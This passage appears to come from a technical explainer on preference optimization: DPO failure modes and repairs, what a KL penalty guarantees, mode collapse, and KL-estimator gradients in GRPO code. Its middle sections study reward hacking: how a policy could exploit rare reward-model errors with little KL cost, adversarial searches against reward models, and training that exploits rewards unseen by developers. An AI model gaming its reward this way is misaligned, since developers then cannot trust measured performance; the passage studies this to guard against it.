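Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Much of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, which is the "No over Never" problem with full-length responses. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

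Razin and colleagues fixed this by filtering the data. CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, so they normalized the scores for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Most of the high-scoring pairs had two responses of the same type. Training on the remaining pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made the rate drop again. Adding a supervised term for the preferred responses to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less.

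The failure didn't show in the loss curve, but anyone who measured refusals would have noticed it. A developer who looked only at general chat quality might have missed it. Plotting $\log\pi(y_w)$ over training takes almost no extra work and would have given developers an early reason to investigate.

### When the preferred response ought to fall

A falling curve can be harmless, though. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of "yes", which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. They also note that DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, so displacement must often be harmless there, and they don't claim the refusal result is typical.

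The size of a drop in log-probability can also be misleading. If the log-probability of a 200-token response drops by 10, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the probability of each token falls by only about 5% on average.

The intended objective may even require the preferred response's probability to fall. Under the KL-regularized optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which depends on all the alternatives. In the four-response example with $\beta=1$, if response 1 has reward 1, response 2 has reward 0 and the two unseen responses each have reward 3, the correct policy is (0.06, 0.02, 0.46, 0.46). The preferred response drops from 25% to 6% because it is better than response 2 but much worse than the two unseen responses.

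That policy looks a lot like the degenerate one. The comparison between responses 1 and 2 can't be used to distinguish the two policies, because it contains no information about responses 3 and 4. A developer has to sample from the trained model and judge which responses have gained probability.

### What the repairs change

Most repairs add a term to the DPO loss that depends on the probability of a single response. Three of them are easy to compare on the four-response example.

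- DPO+NLL adds $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$, the ordinary supervised loss (negative log-likelihood) on the preferred response.
- DPO-Positive (DPOP), due to Pal and colleagues, subtracts $\lambda\max(0,-h_\theta(y_w))$ from the gap, a penalty that applies when the preferred response falls below its reference probability.
- Bounded DPO (BDPO), which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose, replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$.

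| Loss | At (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | At (0.01, 0.0001, 0.495, 0.495) | Policies at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.49 | any with $\pi_2=0$ and $\pi_1>0$ |
| IPO | 0.093 | 0.002 | any with $\pi_1=148\,\pi_2$ |
| DPOP, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | any with $\pi_2=0$ and $\pi_1>0$ |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | 0.96 | 5.09 | only $\pi_1=1$ |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.83 | only $\pi_1=1$ |

All three repairs put the two policies in the right order. DPOP does so only by penalizing the fall in the preferred response's probability. It still assigns a loss of just 0.38 to (0.25, 0.0001, 0.375, 0.375), where all the probability that response 2 lost has gone to the unseen responses. DPO+NLL depends heavily on $\alpha$, and when $\alpha$ is below about 0.026 it ranks the two policies as DPO does. Cho and colleagues calculate that at the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the supervised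 term pushes the preferred response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, so the method at those settings is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

BDPO pushes down less on the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. Cho and colleagues prove that if there is one pair and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response's probability never drops below $1-\lambda$ times its reference value. But for any $\beta$, the policy that minimizes BDPO's loss always gives the preferred response, as with DPO+NLL. Both repairs control where the probability goes but leave the hard-label problem unsolved. IPO fixes that problem but doesn't control where the probability goes.

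Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, addresses both problems by restoring the part of the KL term that DPO leaves out. They can't sum over every response, so they group all the unseen ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labeled responses. The version for pairwise data adds a tie between this hyper response and each labeled one. With half the sampling weight on the labeled responses, the optimum in the four-response example at $\beta=1$ gives response 1 about 40%, response 2 about 14% and the two unseen responses about 47% between them. The loss does not determine how the unseen responses divide their share. At $\beta=0.1$ response 1 gets 99%, and as $\beta$ grows all three probabilities approach their values under the reference.

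For responses hundreds of tokens long, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both policies, so its implicit reward is close to zero. The ties then keep each labeled response near its own reference probability, a constraint that DPO lacks. A simpler way to add this constraint is to give each response its own target. Cal-DPO, one of the losses that *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares, adds a squared penalty when the log-ratio to the reference differs from $1/(2\beta)$ for the winner or $-1/(2\beta)$ for the loser.

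Other repairs replace the hard label. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then fit the policy's implicit reward gaps to the reward model's gaps, which are finite. Their guarantee requires pairs that cover all possible responses, but humans don't need to label these pairs. They also tried adding a forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses the reference often produces. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the rankings, so the data include how much better the winning response was. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived, as does chi-squared regularization.

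### How well the repairs work

The training curves match the algebra. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely. Under DPOP, DPO+NLL and BDPO, the preferred responses became more likely, but DPO+NLL pushed their probability toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference model.

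The benchmark gains are smaller. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with DPO+NLL, 26.5 with DPOP and 27.2 with BDPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, 73.5, 72.5 and 74.3, in the same order. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the sampling error with 541 test prompts is close to 2 points, so the ranking of the repairs could easily change with new runs or prompts.

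Guo and colleagues report larger differences on some tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and picked the best $\beta$ for each method. The pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 19.2 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjustment for length, it scored 20.2% to DPO's 18.4%. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. In a run on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's response length and win rate stayed steady.

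Fisch and colleagues tested their methods on summarization, using training data they had skewed by length. When shorter summaries won at least half of the training pairs, even though the true reward tended to be higher for longer ones, every method that used a reward model beat DPO and IPO. The forward KL penalty alone gave no advantage over DPO and IPO, although in theory it is the part that stops probability from escaping. Finite targets seem to have mattered more in that setting. On unskewed data the gain was slight, with their best method winning 49.7% of direct comparisons against DPO and losing 46.9%.

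Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a loss has a sensible minimum. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO but many other variants, including IPO, do not, and Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most practitioners. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, adds a fixed margin and drops the reference policy. For two responses of equal length, its loss still depends only on the ratio of their probabilities and keeps falling as that ratio grows. SimPO has both of DPO's flaws and no reference policy to return to, so its success must come from something other than a sensible minimum, perhaps the correction for length.

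The other option is to change the data, but recent work disagrees about how. Raheja and Pochhi cite a study in which better preference data improved results by 8%, against 2.5% for switching from DPO to PPO. That favors careful selection, but selection by CHES discards most of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding the pairs that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps difficult pairs and trains on the data as a curriculum, and it did better than DPOP and DPO+NLL when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue but also argues that similar pairs may carry useful information, even if a loss based on the gap can't use them safely. These results are compatible with the refusal experiment, because UltraFeedback covers general requests, where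 a displaced response often has an acceptable substitute, while the substitute for a refusal is usually compliance.

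## What an exactly computed KL penalty guarantees

DPO's loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. Reinforcement learning on the KL-regularized objective applies a penalty over all the responses the policy gives, so moving probability to unseen text is penalized too. If the training program computes this penalty exactly, which many programs don't, the optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. This policy can make a single response millions of times more likely than the reference does, although developers usually think of it as staying close to the reference. The KL divergence averages the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so such a large change to one response may barely affect the average.

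### Rare responses with huge reward errors

Suppose the reference gives some response with probability $10^{-9}$, the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000, and the other responses average 0. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference, has

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}=0.161-0.010=0.151.$$

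The measured average reward rises by 10 with a KL of 0.15 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). For comparison, if ordinary rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.15 nats can raise their average by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.15}=0.55$.

With a mistaken reward of 20, raising that response's probability to 1% still uses 0.15 nats of KL but adds only 0.2 to the expected reward, so a policy allowed that much KL does better by improving its ordinary responses. Under a penalty, an error starts to dominate when it exceeds $\beta\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the response's reference probability, which here gives a threshold of $20.7\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and a reward of 0 for every other response, an error of 1,000 raises the response's probability to essentially 100% and the objective by 979. An error of 20 raises the probability to 33% but the objective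 by only 0.40, and an error of 15 raises the probability to only 0.3%.

The size of the errors to expect at a probability of $10^{-9}$ depends on the tail of the reward distribution. With that probability, a standard normal variable exceeds 6, an exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 20.7, and a Student t variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds about 1,000, because its tail shrinks roughly as $t^{-3}$.

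Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this difference determines what a KL penalty can guarantee. They call the distribution of $X$ heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{st}\,\Pr(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0,$$

which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL as small as you like. The proof constructs them:

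1. Pick a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold.
2. Those responses all score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$.
3. The KL is at most about $(c/t)\log\big(1/\Pr(X>t)\big)$. For a tail of $t^{-3}$ this is $3c\log t/t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

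For a gain of $c=10$, a response that scores a million needs a probability of only one in 100,000, and the KL is about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, step 3 gives a KL of about 10 nats for the same gain, however large $t$ is.

The measured reward is $V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. If $V$ has a light tail, a small KL can change the average of $V$ only slightly. The policies in the proof can therefore have an enormous measured reward while their responses are no better than the untrained model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

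The penalty does work if $V$ and $X$ are independent and have light tails. The printed proof seems to assume its conclusion in the last step, but a shorter argument avoids this. The optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore raises the average true value as long as the optimum exists, and raises it without limit if $V$ has no upper limit.

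Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and absent otherwise. The highest scores then all come from responses with errors, so selecting for ever higher measured reward raises the true value only to 1. (They give the limit as 0, but among responses with errors, those with $V$ near 1 need a smaller error to reach any given score.)

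### What the measured tails look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, because they included an outlier, but they were consistent with a light tail.

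They also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 in average reward, so a KL penalty protects against an error like this. (The paper prints 0.026 for the gain, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

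This evidence is reassuring about those two models, but it is limited for very rare events. A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about events with a probability of $10^{-9}$, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

A defender of the penalty can also reply that training has to find such a response before it can exploit it. If the policy stayed near the reference, the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used would have only a 0.2% chance of including a response of probability $10^{-9}$. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same theorem, objected that rewards this large would be easy to spot as outliers during training. The post's author then changed its description of the bad policy from "impossible" to "difficult" to tell from the base policy by its actions. The author still worried that future training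 methods might exploit a reward without sampling the responses where developers can see them.

If the error has a truly heavy tail, the flaw is in the objective itself, which has no maximum at any $\beta$ because $Z$ is infinite. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so every error is finite, but the $\beta$ required may be too large to be useful. In the example it would have to exceed 48, and a true reward gap of 1 would then change the odds by only 2%. Bounding the reward avoids the problem if extreme true values don't matter. Kwa and colleagues give the counterexample of a trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its developers clipped them in the reward.

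The other option is to use a different penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite under a broad class of heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, so the ratio is averaged before the logarithm shrinks it. For the policy that gives the bad response 1% of the time, this divergence is 11.5, while the KL is 0.15. In the paper's experiments, which included token-level attacks on a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties limited the growth of extreme rewards and kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did.

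### Ordinary errors on poorly covered responses

Bounded rewards can still be wrong, most often on responses that the comparisons seldom include. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to protect the policy from these errors. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square size on responses from the reference. For any policy $\pi$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

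$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\Big]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big].$$

(Their version uses errors in reward differences, because comparisons provide information only about differences.) The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ equals $1+2D_{\chi^2}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. It can be large even when the KL is small. In the earlier example, the KL was 0.15 but $C^\pi$ was 100,000, so the average error under the policy could be over 300 times its size under the reference.

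Their illustration has four responses and $n$ comparisons between draws from the reference. With $n=100$, the chance that no comparison includes $a_1$ or $a_2$ is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. If that happens, the true reward and one that swaps the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ fit the data equally well. Suppose the fitted reward is the swapped one. The last two columns show its optimal policies at $\beta=0.1$, first with a KL penalty and then with the sum of KL and chi-squared penalties.

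| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | KL | KL + chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 2.9% |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The KL-regularized policy ends up worse than the reference because it puts too much probability on a response that nobody compared. It also gives $a_0$ less often than the reference does, even though $a_0$ wins most of its comparisons with $a_3$.

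$\chi^2$-Preference Optimization (χPO) builds the second penalty into DPO. Let $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO uses $\beta\log z$ as the implicit reward, and χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z+\log z),$$

then clips the difference between the two responses to a fixed range. In DPO, a response's probability grows exponentially with its implicit reward. In χPO, the growth is close to linear once $z$ exceeds 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, KL can multiply a response's probability by as much as 22,000, while the mixed penalty limits the factor to roughly 11. The logarithm stays in the formula because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, where DPO's substitution of policy for reward no longer works.

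Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, and with $\beta$ tuned to the comparison policy $\pi'$, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that of $\pi'$ by at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The policy therefore competes with any alternative that the reference covers well, whereas DPO's error depends on the worst-covered policy it might choose. The theorem assumes that:

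- annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both responses in each pair come from the reference;
- true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$;
- the model can represent the optimum of the mixed objective;
- no policy's implicit rewards differ by more than $V_{\max}$.

The theorem is useful for identifying what the error depends on, but not as a numerical bound for a language model. With a billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and $n$ would have to be larger than that for the bound to be useful.

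It is less clear from the four-response example whether KL itself is at fault or only a small $\beta$. At $\beta=0.22$ the KL-regularized policy gets a true reward of 0.42, and with $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.11$ it gets 0.49, close to the 0.5 it would get by always giving $a_0$. Huang and colleagues base their claim that no $\beta$ fixes DPO on a more elaborate construction in an appendix. They also show there that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't secure the guarantee either.

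Their experiment also suggests that χPO's main advantage is that its performance drops less under badly chosen settings. They trained Pythia-1B on summarization and had GPT-4o judge the results. At $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, a standard setup, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the error. After four epochs, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO's win rate fell from 14.7% after one epoch to 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50% and 53%.

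Some researchers would keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, have the reward model output a distribution of possible rewards, and derive the pessimistic score

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

In the example, a reward model that gave equal weight to the two candidate reward functions would assign $a_1$ and $a_2$ scores of 0.07 each at $\beta=0.1$. The KL-regularized optimal policy would then choose $a_0$ 99% of the time, which beats the chi-squared policy. The difficulty is getting a reward model to represent its own uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which KL regularization helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but with a pessimistic one the policy did better without the regularization.

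The optimum doesn't fully determine the result of training. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and repeats this for $k$ rounds. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the final optimum is the same as that of a single run with the weaker coefficient $\beta/k$. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), the two procedures reached similar measured rewards, but resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward.

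### Loss of variety

Even when the reward is perfectly accurate, a KL penalty can also fail to preserve the variety of the reference model's responses, though developers often expect it to. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimum concentrates on one kind of answer, so better training would only reduce variety further. They start from the fact that the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap.

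If two responses have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. A response that was 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta=0.01$, the exponential is $e^{10}$, so the odds change by a factor of about 22,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and hardly anyone would want such a slight preference to nearly eliminate the other response.

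Changing to the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, doesn't remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum also keeps the reference's ratio between equally good answers. However, a reward gap has less effect under the forward KL. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference, the same gap and $\beta$ give odds of about 20 to 1.

When the rewards are unequal, the problem comes from the settings. The reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 1.1 at $\beta=1$. The appendix of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that KL regularization prevents collapse because every response the reference can give keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities do stay nonzero, but this is a very weak guarantee, since one part in 22,000 is also nonzero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse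 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty can only counteract, and only with careful tuning.

When answers earn equal rewards, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies tasks where an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the only three correct answers have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 under the reference, they have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in the limit. This preserves the reference's variety among correct answers, but it does not make all three equally likely, even if the designer wanted that.

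After reinforcement learning, reasoning models get more questions right on the first try, but the chance that at least one of many samples is correct sometimes falls below the base model's. If the checker is accurate, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective raises the probability of every correct answer, so a drop means that either the model can't represent the optimum or training didn't reach it.

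Dymetman illustrates the effect of a limited model with three-token sequences, which count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. At $\beta=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on a single sequence. The objective can't explain this narrowing from three sequences to one, although Dymetman blames it for the collapse. Spreading the probability over all three repeating sequences is just as accurate and has a lower KL, so it scores higher at every $\beta$. Gradient ascent must have stalled, and Dymetman reports that it also collapsed for a model without this limit.

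The main language-model test in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper has the same ambiguity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. At several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. For most, it was 1, the base model's more frequent answer. But the optimum keeps the base model's ratio, so a model that started at 3 to 1 should have stayed there. If some of the runs settled on 2, as "most" implies, they can't have reached the same optimum as the others. The collapse therefore probably came from training, not from the objective.

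Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the optimum directly. It picks an anchor $z$, the good response that the reference gives most often, and replaces the reward of every response above a quality threshold with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the optimum makes all the good responses equally likely. At $\beta=0.01$, a bonus of only 0.027 offsets a 15-to-1 disadvantage. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA gave both answers about equally often. In a test on creative questions, the version with reverse KL scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, against 1.32 for GRPO, and gave slightly more kinds of answer, but both differences are within sampling error.

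MARA depends heavily on the reward being right. If a response with a reference probability of $10^{-9}$ passes the threshold by mistake, it gets a bonus for being rare, and at the optimum it is as likely as the best ordinary answer. The chi-squared and Rényi penalties keep the probability of such responses low, but they also do this to good answers that the reference seldom gives.

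## Checking that the KL penalty in the code has the right gradient

An exact KL penalty requires a sum over every response the policy can give, so training programs estimate it from sampled responses. The usual estimates are right on average, but when a program adds one to the loss and differentiates it, the expected gradient can be zero or the gradient of a different penalty. GRPO's published pseudocode has this fault. A developer can find it by working out the expected gradient for a policy with two possible outcomes and comparing it with the gradient of the exact KL.

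### Three estimates of the KL

For a response $y$ drawn from the policy, the common estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad k_2=\frac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=k_1+\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1.$$

John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, compared them in a 2020 blog post as ways to measure the KL. The average of k1 is the KL by definition, but single values vary a lot and can be negative, which the KL never is. k3 adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ to k1. This term averages to zero under $\pi$, so k3 has the same average as k1. The term is large where k1 is very negative, so it removes much of the noise, and k3 is never below zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2 averages to half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL. This is close to the KL only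 when the two policies are similar.

Suppose the policy gives two outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each with probability 0.5.

| Estimate | First outcome (80%) | Second outcome (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

The true KL is 0.193. On average, k3 equals this value, with about a third of k1's noise, which is why GRPO's developers chose it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives low variance and non-negativity as k3's two advantages.

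k3 can also be the noisier of the two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, used both to estimate the KL of a narrow normal distribution from a standard normal one. The standard deviation of k1 was about 0.7 in each of four runs of 10,000 samples, while k3's ranged from 1.5 to 27, because its true variance is infinite in that case. A language model has finitely many responses of limited length, so the variance stays finite, but it can become very large if the policy has nearly abandoned responses that the reference often gives.

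### What automatic differentiation leaves out

The average of a quantity $f_\theta(y)$ under the policy is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)f_\theta(y)$. The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f_\theta(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{path-wise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{score-function}}.$$

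The path-wise term measures how $f$ changes for responses already drawn. The score-function term measures how the policy's chance of drawing each response changes.

Automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, treats the sampled responses as fixed data. It doesn't account for how changing the parameters would change the samples, so it returns only the path-wise term. For the reward, reinforcement learning code adds the missing score-function term by multiplying each reward by $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ before differentiating.

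Code can add the KL estimate to the loss, as in GRPO, or subtract it from the reward, as in PPO. In the loss, the estimate contributes only its path-wise term to the gradient. In the reward, it is a fixed number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$, so it contributes only its score-function term. Whether the missing term matters depends on which KL estimator is used.

- The path-wise term of k1 is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. As a loss, k1 therefore adds noise and no penalty. All of the KL's gradient is in the score-function term, so k1 works in the reward.
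- Differentiating k2 gives $k_1\nabla\log\pi$, exactly the step that k1 gives in the reward. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but as a loss it has the right gradient.
- Differentiating k3 gives $(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi$. Its average is $-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which is the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)\big)$.

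Tang and Munos published these results in June 2025 in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, which uses "reverse" for the divergence called forward here. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three gradients. Liu and colleagues present it as their own discovery that k2 as a loss matches k1 in the reward, though Tang and Munos had derived k2's gradient four months earlier.

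### The gradients with two outcomes

In the example, let the parameter be the log-odds of the first outcome. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.2 for the first outcome and −0.8 for the second. The exact gradient of the reverse KL is $0.8\times0.2\times\log(0.8/0.2)=0.222$. This is positive, so a gradient descent step on the KL lowers the log-odds and moves the policy closer to 50–50.

| Estimate and placement | Gradient if the first outcome comes up | Gradient if the second comes up | Average |
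|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |
| k3 in both | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |

When k3 is in the loss, its gradient is 0.300, which is the gradient of the forward KL, $0.8-0.5$. When k3 is in the reward, the gradient is −0.078, which has the wrong sign and pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already gives the second outcome too rarely, and k3 is larger for that outcome (0.584 against 0.095). Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore makes the outcome even rarer. With two outcomes and a uniform reference, the sign is wrong at every probability except one half.

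The two k3 terms add up to the correct gradient, $0.300-0.078=0.222$. Their sum also equals k1's step on each outcome, because the $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ terms cancel before averaging. The gradient from k3, used correctly, is therefore exactly as noisy as the gradient from k1 in the reward, and this removes the reason for choosing k3. When k3 is used in the loss alone, its gradient is noisier than k2's, with a standard deviation of 0.45 compared with 0.26.

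Tang and Munos point out that k3's effect as a penalty is accidental. Multiplying its $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$ term by any constant leaves the average of the estimate equal to the KL. But in the loss, that constant also multiplies the gradient, so a constant meant only to reduce noise determines the strength of the penalty, which disappears when the constant is zero.

Still, low variance does limit the error in the gradient. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, the omitted score-function term is the covariance between the estimate and $\nabla\log\pi$, which can't be large if the estimate hardly varies. Near the reference, k3 varies far less than k1, so its omitted term is tiny. When the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the reverse KL has a gradient of 0.0497 and k3 in the loss gives 0.0500, a difference nobody would notice in a run that stayed this close to the reference.

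### The policy that k3 trains toward

A wrong gradient that still pointed toward the right optimum would only change the speed of training. With a reward in the objective, the optimum changes too. If each response is a single draw, k3 in the loss maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the forward KL, and Tang and Munos give the solution:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-r(y)},$$

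where the constant $c$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$. The reverse-KL optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{10}$ and gives the worse one a probability of about 0.005%. For the forward KL, the probabilities sum to 1 when $0.05/(c-1)+0.05/c=1$, so $c=1.052$ and the worse response has a probability of 4.8%, about a thousand times as much. At $\beta=1$, the worse response has similar probabilities under the reverse and forward KL, 27% and 29%.

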